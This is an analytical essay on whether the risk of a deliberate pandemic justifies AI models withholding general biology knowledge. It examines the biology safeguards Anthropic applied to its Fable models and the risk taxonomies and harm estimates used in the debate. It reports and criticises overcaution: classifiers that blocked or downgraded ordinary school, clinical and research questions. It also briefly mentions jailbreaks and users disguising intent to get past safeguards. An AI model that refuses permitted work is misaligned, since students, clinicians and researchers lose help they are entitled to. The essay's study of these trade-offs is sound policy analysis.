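# Whether the risk of a deliberate pandemic justifies AI models withholding general biology knowledge

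## How AI companies came to withhold answers about biology

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, is trained on a vast body of text that includes biology textbooks, scientific papers and online discussion of laboratory work. It can explain how a virus copies itself, what a blood test means or why an experiment failed. Since 2025 the companies that build the most capable models have blocked some of these answers, or passed the question to a weaker model, because the same help might let somebody start an epidemic on purpose. Knowledge that can be used for both good and harm is called dual-use.

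The worst fear is of a pandemic-class agent, a pathogen that spreads between people well enough to cause a large epidemic from a small release. Anthrax is not one, because people who inhale its spores fall ill but do not infect others. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists this potential for spread first among its reasons for worrying about biology in particular. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that cheaper synthesis of genetic material, standard reagent kits and easily bought equipment have eroded some of the practical obstacles that incidentally protected the public. The company still placed the whole subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios".

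Most of biology has little to do with such an agent. The dispute is over how much general life-science knowledge (the biology taught in courses or used routinely in clinics and laboratories) a company may withhold to be sure of catching the small part that would help an attacker. Anthropic changed how much it withheld more than once in 2026 with a single family of models, Claude Fable, and the case illustrates most of the issues in the dispute.

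### Classifiers and fallbacks

A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds one. Staff write a set of rules, called a constitution, to separate permitted content from safeguarded content. They develop training examples from the rules, and the classifier learns the distinction from those examples. It can flag harmless questions (false positives) or miss dangerous ones (false negatives). It also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get past it.

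Anthropic blocks biology requests that are plainly harmful or involve dual-use research. To allow for error, it also blocks the seemingly harmless requests closest to these, which it concedes are very likely benign. It calls this the safety margin. A developer needs a wide margin when its classifier cannot yet tell similar requests apart, so how much it blocks depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the danger of the subject.

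When the classifier flags a request, the system can refuse it or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Fable uses a fallback and tells the user when it happens. A student whose question about enzymes is flagged still gets an answer, from a model that would have counted as excellent a few months before. The user loses the benefit of the stronger model's skill, and that loss is greater for harder questions.

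It also matters that biology users knew they had received a weaker answer, because Anthropic was at first less open about another subject. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours of Fable 5's release over a paragraph in its 319-page system card, the document in which a developer discloses its safety tests. According to the paragraph, the model would weaken its answers about cutting-edge AI development without telling users.

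### The launch of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The model belonged to a class the company calls Mythos. In April, Anthropic had given the first Mythos model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and operators of critical software. A few vetted partners received the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. For everyone else, the system sent flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

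At launch, Anthropic wrote that "most requests" on biology and chemistry would fall back; in August the company described the same setting as one that blocked almost all biology queries. Robert Hart of The Verge found that Fable 5 handed even basic school questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had conceded in its launch announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users, but added that safeguards of all kinds were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Because that average includes people who never ask about biology, it understates how often the fallback affected biology students, who would have met it in most sessions.

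Anthropic had previously filtered only a narrow selection of biology questions connected with bioweapons. It said it no longer trusted so narrow a filter because it had come to worry about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. As an example of that improvement, Anthropic described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use as delivery vehicles. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the firm Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat AI systems dedicated to proteins, despite having no explicit training for the task. Anthropic argued that the same skill could, in the wrong hands, help to design a dangerous virus. That is a long inference, since by the company's own account shell assembly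 is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. But the test does show a general-purpose chatbot outperforming specialist tools on a real virology task, which a filter limited to a short list of weapons questions would not have covered.

Anthropic explained the rest of its reasoning in August. It judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning that the model's help could significantly raise the person's chance of completing a task, compared with the other tools they have. It also argued that good and bad purposes in biology often look alike from outside. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic also cited the US intelligence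 community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It concluded that misuse in such a field "could potentially be catastrophic".

Only the launch date explains why a school question should fall back. A precise classifier takes repeated rounds of training and testing, and Anthropic could either wait for one or launch with a crude one. The company estimated that waiting would have delayed the model for everybody by "weeks or months". It launched Fable 5 in June with the crude classifier, which gave programmers and analysts the model sooner but disadvantaged people with biology questions. This is a respectable argument for a temporary measure, but it weakens with each month that passes. Once the classifier has improved, Anthropic will have to justify whatever it still blocks by the danger alone.

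Customers had little time to test the first version. On 12 June Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government directed it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing on the export-control order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Excluding the suspension, the broadest biology block was in use for about forty days.

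### The revision of August 2026

Over the summer Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5, a model one step below Fable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Anthropic attached no biology fallback to Opus 5 because it considered the model less dangerous in the life sciences. Opus 5 then replaced Opus 4.8 as the model that answers Fable's blocked biology questions. This softened the restriction because Opus 5 was a better substitute, although the same questions were still blocked. It also meant that blocked Fable users got their answers from a model anyone could have chosen directly.

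Anthropic loosened its biology classifier on 7 August. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in detail, taken comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the system on new data. They then checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content. In the company's own testing, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework would now mostly get through, and health professionals could expect more help with clinical tasks. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called the change "a careful bet".

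Anthropic kept the block on requests it considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. It said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The policy treats education and virology differently, but a virology course is both, and it is unclear from Anthropic's published account whether a medical student's questions about viral replication would be blocked.

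In August Anthropic presented the 85% figure as a fall in biology-related fallbacks across its products. When it launched the next model in September, it described the same improvement as classifiers firing 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the first measure would count a researcher's blocked question about a toxin. Both figures are relative, so without the number of fallbacks before the change, nobody outside the company can work out how many legitimate questions Fable still turns away.

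### From Fable 5.1 to December 2026

Shortly before that September launch, Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. In the same announcement, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus-class models. This kept them, for the time being, from using the company's best general model, although Anthropic has said that it sees AI's greatest opportunity in biology and medicine.

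Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model kept the August improvement for elementary and medical questions, while questions about life-science research and development still went to Opus. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, was more capable in biology than Mythos 5 but fell short of the next risk tier in the company's rules, so Anthropic kept the limits on research biology that it had applied to Mythos 5. It also gave professionals a way around these limits through an access programme developed with the US government, which was at first available only to organisations in the United States.

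Later that month, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) linked the disclosure to the stronger limits on dual-use research in the latest models. If Anthropic read the activity correctly, the episode supports its worry about trained people over its older worry about amateurs. But "could support" is a weak claim, because much legitimate work could also support a weapon. That same difficulty led Anthropic to block so much.

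Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards made it possible to offer the model to all users. As of December 2026, the classifier still flags many biology queries and sends them elsewhere. Life scientists whose work suffers can apply for verification. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the version with looser safeguards.

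Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends a newer model, Opus 5.5, for most everyday work, but flagged biology questions still go to Opus 5. This may be because Opus 5.5 is too capable at biology. On a protein-design test reported on the same page, it scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, ahead of Mythos 5.1 at 79.1% and not far behind Mythos 5.2 at 85.1%. A fallback only works as a safeguard if it is less capable than the model it replaces, so if the fallback stays the same, each new release widens the gap between the help a blocked biologist gets and the help everyone else gets.

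### Earlier steps and the companies' risk levels

Fable launched with the broadest of these restrictions, but the practice had started a year before. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. The company had not established that Opus 4 could help someone with a basic science education to build a weapon, but it later explained that rising test scores meant it could no longer confidently rule this out. It responded with classifiers that blocked a narrow class of information. In June 2025 OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warned that the company expected its coming models to reach "High" capability, which its rules define as meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. The following month OpenAI applied the classification to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence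 that the model could give such help. That August Google also took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose test results had reached an early-warning threshold for weapons risks. Each company acted because it could not prove its model safe, which is a much easier condition to meet than proof of danger.

Anthropic has since set two thresholds for the risk. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, defines the first, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed it, but rated the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". The second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz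 (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but complained that Anthropic had never made clear what result would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because readers who don't know where the threshold lies cannot tell how close the results came to it. In the exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but they also estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

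Between the ASL-3 filter of 2025 and the Fable block of 2026, the attacker Anthropic had in mind changed from a novice to an expert or a state laboratory. A novice needs a lot of explicit help, and a narrow filter may catch the request. An expert or a state laboratory needs less help and can phrase the request as routine science, so a company that wants to stop them has to withhold some routine science too. This hinders millions of users, including students, doctors and researchers, in their daily work. The benefit, if there is one, is the prevention of a rare catastrophe, which is hard to demonstrate because nobody can point to an epidemic that didn't happen.

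## Stating what is withheld and what the argument must show

How much routine science a company has to withhold depends on where it draws lines within biology. A term like "virology" covers everything from school lessons to weapons work, so nobody can sensibly judge a restriction on all of it at once. Researchers have published several ways of dividing the subject, which differ most in how they treat harmless knowledge closely related to the dangerous part.

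### Dividing biology by risk

The most detailed scheme comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 542 questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions by hand, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review. Marshall and colleagues sorted the questions into three sets and recommended who should get answers to each.

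The catastrophe avoidance set (249 questions) covers the narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or evading the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. It comes closest to "high-risk detail", the small part of biological knowledge that would directly help someone obtain, make or release a dangerous agent. Marshall and colleagues want developers to remove this material from the training data and to have models refuse to provide it to anyone except vetted researchers who check whether the removal worked.

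The biomedical dual-use research set (149 questions) covers general methods of engineering viruses, measuring them and growing them over many generations. The recommendation is that models refuse to answer these questions for the public but answer them for scientists whose identity the developer has verified and whose institution oversees their work. The related biology set (144 questions) ranges from biochemistry to parasitology, and models should always answer its questions. Ten of its 24 themes are "close to boundary", meaning they contain harmless questions about risky subjects, such as the structure of viruses, the mathematics of epidemics or the diplomatic history of weapons programmes.

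All three sets include virology. The catastrophe avoidance set covers altering which hosts a virus can infect, the dual-use research set covers rebuilding a virus from its genetic code, and the related biology set covers the ordinary viral life cycle. Under this scheme, a medical student who asks how viruses replicate should therefore get an answer. When a company says it blocks "virology", outsiders cannot tell from that word how much it withholds.

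The sizes of the three sets reflect the design of the test, not how common such questions are. A model should refuse almost three quarters of the questions when a member of the general public asks them, yet Marshall and colleagues describe the dangerous part of biology as a tiny fraction of tens of millions of published articles. They also concede that experts must use subjective judgement to set the thresholds. AI firms paid some of the development costs but had no say in the categories.

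Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, relied on official lists instead of judgement. Their 141 prompts all concern protein design and come in matched threes, which set the same task and differ only in the protein. The rules for sorting them are mechanical:

- A prompt is benign if it concerns a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- It is borderline if the protein comes from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
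- It is dual-use if the organism is a select agent (one whose possession the US government regulates) or requires level 4 containment, or if the protein database labels the protein a toxin.

Anybody can apply these rules and get the same result, which is an advantage over expert opinion. But they classify prompts by organism and don't account for what the person wants to do. Designing a protein that binds a bacterial toxin counts as dual-use, though such a protein might be a first step toward an antidote. Weidener and colleagues evidently saw this problem, because they wrote a separate set of 15 prompts that every model should refuse. Each of these had to involve a dangerous organism, aim explicitly at greater harm, ask for practical instructions and have no defensive or medical purpose.

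SecureBio labeled only 82 of the 249 catastrophe avoidance questions as involving an agent on the US list or the list kept by the Australia Group, an export-control forum of governments. A filter that blocked only questions about listed agents would miss about two thirds of this set, which is the most dangerous one, and would still interrupt a good deal of work on vaccines and treatments.

What falls within Anthropic's safety margin, by contrast, depends on how precise the classifier is, so the margin could shrink in August even if the biology stayed the same. It seems to include much of the same material as SecureBio's close-to-boundary themes, where the two Claude models that refused the most harmless questions made most of their mistakes. SecureBio wants models to answer every question on those themes, while Anthropic deliberately blocks some of them.

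### Vaccines, venom and the boundary

Anthropic's two examples of dual-use work, live vaccines and captopril, make the boundary hard to draw for different reasons. Producing a live vaccine takes some of the same skills as spreading a disease. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, methods for making vaccines can also be used to engineer and produce pathogenic viruses. The overlap is in the practical steps, so rewording the question will not remove it.

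The venom harms people by making their blood pressure crash, and captopril is useful because it lowers blood pressure, so the harm and the benefit depend on the same fact. A classifier that blocked questions about how venom injures people would also have blocked the first step towards the drug.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) generalises the difficulty using the question of which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and an attacker might want it too. According to the paper, the harm in this grey zone depends on who is asking and why, which the content of the question does not settle. If that is right, sorting questions by content will fail in the grey zone, however finely it is done, and SecureBio's proposal to open its dual-use set to verified scientists is a way to add the missing information about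 the person asking.

The venom in the captopril example does not spread from one person to the next, a point Anthropic did not mention. A poisoner therefore harms only the people the poison reaches. A company that withholds knowledge because of the danger of a pandemic needs a separate justification for withholding toxicology.

Biosecurity specialists have argued for this focus on spread. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that developers and governments test AI models first for capabilities that could lead to a pandemic in people, or to a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. There may be little chance of stopping such an outbreak once it begins. They thought it infeasible to test for every possible biological accident or misdeed, and expected that trying would result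 in too much "lost scientific knowledge and public-health preparedness".

The published version of the paper, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, adds that toxins and pathogens that do not spread are "self-limited", however dangerous they are to the people exposed. The paper acknowledges that its order of priority departs from traditional biosafety, which gives more attention to smaller, more common accidents. But US policy on risky research already uses the same order, giving the highest priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, whichever pathogen the scientists start from.

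Pannu and colleagues reject lists of pathogens as a basis for testing AI. Lists are easy to follow, but biologists increasingly take parts from one organism to give new traits to another, and a list can make people feel safer than they are. They recommend targeted tests of what a model enables someone to do, such as making a pathogen spread more easily.

They were writing about what to test before a model's release, and largely about models trained on biological data. Deciding which questions a chatbot should refuse is a separate problem, because a developer may find a dangerous capability in testing and still have no classifier precise enough to block only that capability. But their priorities also apply to refusals. A company that followed them would worry about part of virology and a few methods in neighbouring fields, and would need another reason to block the rest of biology.

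### The premises of the tail-risk argument

A tail risk is a risk of harm from outcomes that are very unlikely and very large. The case for withholding biology on these grounds has seven premises:

1. Some people would start an epidemic on purpose if they could.
2. Help from an AI model raises their chance of succeeding.
3. A successful attack could kill so many people that even a small rise in its probability adds a great deal of expected harm, which is the average harm per year once each possible outcome has been weighted by its probability.
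4. The knowledge that the company withholds makes up an important part of the model's help.
5. Attackers could not easily get the same knowledge elsewhere.
6. The restriction would in practice keep it from them.
7. The harm it prevents is greater than the cost to everyone else who asks.

Public statements tend to focus on the first three premises. Anthropic warned in its September report on misuse, quoted by Common Dreams, that without the right safeguards, models able to make pathogens more dangerous "could have catastrophic consequences". It came closer to the fifth premise in August, when it said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". But it was describing the model as a whole, and a restriction applies to particular answers. A model can give an attacker something unique and still explain the immune system no better than a textbook does.

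Most of these premises are matters of degree, so it helps to replace them with quantities. A restriction is worth having if

H × s × (1 − a) × e × v > N × c

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | The deaths per year, on average, that AI help would add without the restriction |
| s | The share of that help, and so of those deaths, that rests on the withheld knowledge |
| a | The share of this contribution that attackers could get elsewhere |
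| e | The share of the remainder that the restriction stops |
| v | The value of preventing one death, in money |
| N | The number of legitimate requests that the restriction blocks in a year |
| c | The average cost of each of those blocked requests, in money |

The left side is the value of the deaths the restriction prevents in a year, and the right side is the loss to legitimate users over the same year. The quantities s, a and e lie between 0 and 1. Each reduces what the previous step left, so a value of s close to zero, or of a close to one, can reduce a very large H to almost nothing. The value v puts both sides in the same unit, as governments do when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. Whether anyone should add up small inconveniences and weigh the total against deaths is a separate dispute.

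Researchers often estimate AI's contribution by comparing people who have a model with people who have only a search engine. An H based on such a comparison already excludes whatever the search engine supplies, so the term a should cover only other sources, such as rival AI models. Otherwise the calculation discounts the search engine's contribution twice and understates the benefit of the restriction.

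A fallback to a weaker model makes e smaller, because a blocked attacker still gets an answer and the restriction stops only what the weaker model cannot provide. It also makes c smaller, since the student gets an answer too. For an elementary question, the weaker model may do just as well, so the student loses very little and the block protects nobody. For a hard research question, both the student's loss and the protection could be considerable.

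The average c also covers a wide range of effects. Most blocked requests might cause a minute's irritation, while a few might delay an experiment for weeks. If a treatment arrives later because of such delays, c should include the people who die waiting for it.

### Using the whole risk to justify a small part

A common error is to start from H, the entire risk that AI adds, and conclude that a model should withhold some piece of biology, without asking how much of H depends on that piece. In the inequality, H is the same whether a company is deciding about instructions for recreating an extinct virus or a lesson on enzymes. But s is substantial for the instructions and close to zero for the lesson, while N is small for the instructions and enormous for the lesson.

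A broad block can hide this error. Suppose a company withholds everything in SecureBio's three sets. The combined s is high because the catastrophe avoidance set is part of the package, and the inequality may well hold. But if the company then released the related biology, it would keep nearly all the benefit and get rid of most of the cost. Passing the test as a package therefore does not justify each part of the package. A company that wants to widen its block has to show that the *addition* is worth having:

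H × Δs × (1 − a) × e × v > ΔN × c

Here Δs is the extra share of the AI's help that the wider block covers, ΔN is the number of extra legitimate requests it stops, and a, e and c are the values for the added material.

The size of s also depends on the attacker, and Anthropic's concern has shifted from novices to experts. According to the news station WDBO, the company said that the 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it could no longer say the same of current ones. A beginner might gain something from learning how viruses replicate, but a trained virologist already knows this. The shift therefore strengthens the case for withholding research methods and weakens the case for withholding introductory material, which the June 2026 block also covered.

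Anthropic has a better defence of that block, which rests on e. The harmless questions contribute nothing to an attack, but when the classifier is imprecise, blocking them also catches dangerous requests it would otherwise miss. This is a sound argument for a safety margin, and one could test it by counting the dangerous requests that the wider boundary catches and a narrower one misses. Anthropic has not published that count, but it reported that the narrower August classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use content. This suggests that blocking the questions it newly allowed had been adding little protection by then. Blocking them may have added more in June, before the classifier was retrained.

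### Harmless pieces and hidden intent

The strongest reply is that nobody can determine s from a single question. *Why dual use risk bio matters now in LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical polite user who asks a model to check a process or improve a class project. The answers reveal the order of the steps, a range of values or a way to find a fault, and "together, they add up to capability". The post is only an illustration, but Pannu and colleagues reason similarly. They treat each dangerous capability as one component of a larger set of tools and want evaluators to judge it by what it could do combined with the others.

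An early attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from AI models relied on the same idea. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) graded biology as green for general knowledge, yellow for expert-level virology and red for weapons. They proposed removing the yellow knowledge to eliminate the red, reasoning that a model without knowledge of a weapon's precursors and components could not help build one. The yellow category included the engineering of viral vectors, which are used to deliver gene therapy, because the researchers thought that wide public access to such information had little value and could do harm, though a gene therapy laboratory would value that access much more highly.

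Intent is just as hard to detect. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the news station KEYT, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 "distinct research efforts" that might be cause for concern. The users in its case studies were working scientists, and the company closed their accounts as a precaution, though it could not be certain whether they meant any harm. They had disguised the purpose of their work, which Tom's Guide, in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, says is difficult to detect in biology because an individual request can look entirely legitimate. If investigators could not determine a user's intent from a month of activity, a classifier is unlikely to determine it from one question.

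None of the biology cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. That might mean the broad block worked, or it might mean very little, since Fable was available for only about two of the nine months.

Suppose an attack requires three pieces of knowledge and fails if any one is missing. Withholding any single piece would prevent the whole harm, so s equals 1 for each piece, and the three shares add up to 3. A piece that looks trivial can therefore have the highest possible s, and critics of restriction are wrong to assume that s must be small for ordinary knowledge.

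But if every piece is necessary, a company needs to withhold only one. It should choose the piece that the fewest honest people ask for and that is hardest to find elsewhere. Textbook biology is the worst choice on both counts, because millions of people need it and any library has it. The example therefore supports a narrow block on the scarcest piece. A company that expects attackers to sometimes get past that block has reason to withhold a second or third piece as well, chosen the same way.

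It may also be that no single fact matters much and that the AI helps mainly by joining facts together, as when it plans the order of work or explains why a step failed. Li and colleagues recognised that a model that answers every question correctly may still lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps a weapon needs. Models reason far better now than they did in 2024, so this part of the danger has probably grown. Withholding isolated facts does little to reduce it. Restrictions would have to target sustained help with a dangerous project, which is easier to recognise in a month of someone's activity than in one question.

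The reply is therefore strongest for SecureBio's dual-use research set. Experts need that material, a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may ask for it in the same words, and textbooks often give only an outline of it. For related biology, the reply would hold only if an attacker could manage everything else but lacked introductory knowledge. The most likely such attacker is a novice who uses the model as a tutor from the first lesson to the last, but a narrow block would still stop that person at the later lessons.

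## Estimating the harm from a deliberate epidemic

There is very little data for estimating H, the number of deaths a year that AI help would add if companies withheld nothing. No terrorist has yet started an epidemic with an infectious virus, so researchers can't calculate a rate from past cases. Instead, they have estimated each step of an attack separately or asked people with good forecasting records to judge the overall probability.

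### A model of the lone attacker

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Luca Righetti estimated the steps leading to a deliberate epidemic. He considered only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. In his model, they succeed if they release a virus that causes an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people. He chose lone wolves partly because they are among the people least able to carry out such an attack today, so AI has the most room to make a difference.

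The model multiplies six numbers, most of which differ between people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. Righetti estimated them for a baseline without advanced AI help and for a future AI system without safeguards. He assumed a controlled trial had shown that this system raised the share of STEM graduates who could produce a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. He also assumed that it could help them write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges found satisfactory. Where the table gives two values, the second is for the AI system.

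| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could produce a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also manage the rest of the operation | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
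| Chance that a release grows into an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

(The report's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but the calculations treat the figures as success rates.)

The evidence for these numbers is uneven. Degree statistics and wealth surveys give a fair idea of how many people could try, and natural epidemics give a rough idea of how many might die. The laboratory success rates depend mostly on the opinions of experts, who disagreed strongly. Some doubted that even a biologist with a doctorate could reproduce a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could do it with online courses. Righetti estimated how many people would want to try by looking at other rare kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents and airline pilots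 deliberately crashing their planes. The top of his range for each group is 100 times the bottom.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, he gave each one a range and had a computer draw values from the ranges 100,000 times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Eleven reviewers then read a draft and made their own estimates with the same model. Six were specialists and five were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The brackets give 90% ranges, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

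| | Righetti | Median reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Yearly chance with AI help | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year with AI help | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

By his figures, AI help adds 12,000 deaths a year. He valued each death at $8.75 million, following US government practice, and estimated the damage at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. He considers lower values per death defensible for a worldwide estimate. At $3 million, one of the alternatives he lists, the damage would be $36 billion a year.

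Multiplying the central values in the first table shows that biology PhDs account for about 70% of attacks at the baseline but less than a fifth once AI help is available. People without such a doctorate supply about 90% of the added attacks. This H therefore comes almost entirely from amateurs, whereas Anthropic defended its broad 2026 block by citing experts and well-resourced groups. A company that cites the $100 billion to support a block aimed at trained scientists is using an estimate of a different threat.

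Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that people without a biology doctorate would attempt an attack twice as often once AI had improved their chances. Without that doubling, the number of added attacks falls by nearly half. The assumption is plausible, since people are more likely to try what they expect to succeed at, but one reviewer declined to make a similar adjustment because it seemed too speculative.

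The reviewers' medians look close to his results, but individual reviewers disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. One could not see how AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems, while another expected a stronger effect than most people do. Several also objected that a trained biologist would choose and handle a virus better than a graduate in another subject, and so could kill far more people. The model uses the same figure of 2.5 million deaths for both. If the objection is right, the model overstates the harm that newly capable amateurs would do relative to experts.

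### Why the central figures do not multiply

In the simulation, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help is 1.05% (rounded to 1.0% in the report's summary). If such an epidemic kills 2.5 million people, expected deaths should be about 26,000 a year, but Righetti gives 14,000. The same discrepancy appears in the baseline without AI help, where a 0.15% chance implies 3,750 deaths a year and he gives 2,000.

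The report's figure of 2.5 million is a mean, or ordinary average, while the 1.05% and the 14,000 are medians, with half of the simulated results above them and half below. The mean and median are nearly the same for something like adult height, but they differ widely for epidemics. Most epidemics are fairly small and a few are enormous, and the enormous ones raise the mean without changing the median.

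Righetti's 90% range for the deaths in an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. He assumed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve. The median of such a distribution is found by multiplying the two ends of the range and taking the square root:

median = √(100,000 × 10,000,000) = 1,000,000

The mean also depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms. The ends of a 90% range lie 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, and here each end differs from the median by a factor of ten, so σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.4. Then:

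mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 1,000,000 × 2.7 = 2.7 million

This is close to the 2.5 million in the table. Multiplying the medians, 1.05% and 1 million, gives 10,500 deaths a year, much nearer to the reported 14,000. The remaining gap may come from how the simulation adds up the three groups of attackers, since the median of a sum of skewed quantities is usually higher than the sum of their medians.

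Another of Righetti's calculations shows how much the choice between median and mean can matter. He estimated how many people in the United States might attempt such an attack each year, starting from the number who hold beliefs that could motivate one. The median was 0.1 attempts and the mean was 0.46. Over ten years, that amounts to one attempt using the median and between four and five using the mean.

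H in the inequality is an average, so it should be calculated from mean death tolls. The report calls the 14,000 "expected deaths", but that figure is a median, and an expected value is a mean. If the simulated death tolls are roughly lognormal, their 90% ranges imply means about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year at the baseline and 58,000 with AI help. H would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, and the damage about $440 billion instead of $100 billion. A supporter of restriction could fairly object that the headline figure is too low by a factor of four.

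However, the mean is harder to defend as an empirical estimate, because much of it comes from outcomes that nobody has observed. In the distribution above, the worst 5% of epidemics contribute about 40% of the mean. Righetti warned his reviewers that cutting such a distribution off at 10 million deaths lowers its mean from 2.7 million to 1.7 million but hardly changes the median. Historical averages are just as sensitive to extreme cases. Most of the averages he compared for epidemics lay between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, and they fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he left out epidemics that killed more than 100 million people. A company that justifies a restriction by its tail risk has to use the mean, but it should also say how bad it assumes the worst case to be, because that assumption may determine whether the restriction is justified.

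### Asking forecasters for the whole probability

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular capability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the experts held doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

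The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers, and both groups thought that strong safeguards could reverse most of the increase. Multiplying the increase of 1.2 percentage points by a mean of 2.5 million deaths gives 30,000 deaths a year, which is between the two values of H from the lone-attacker model.

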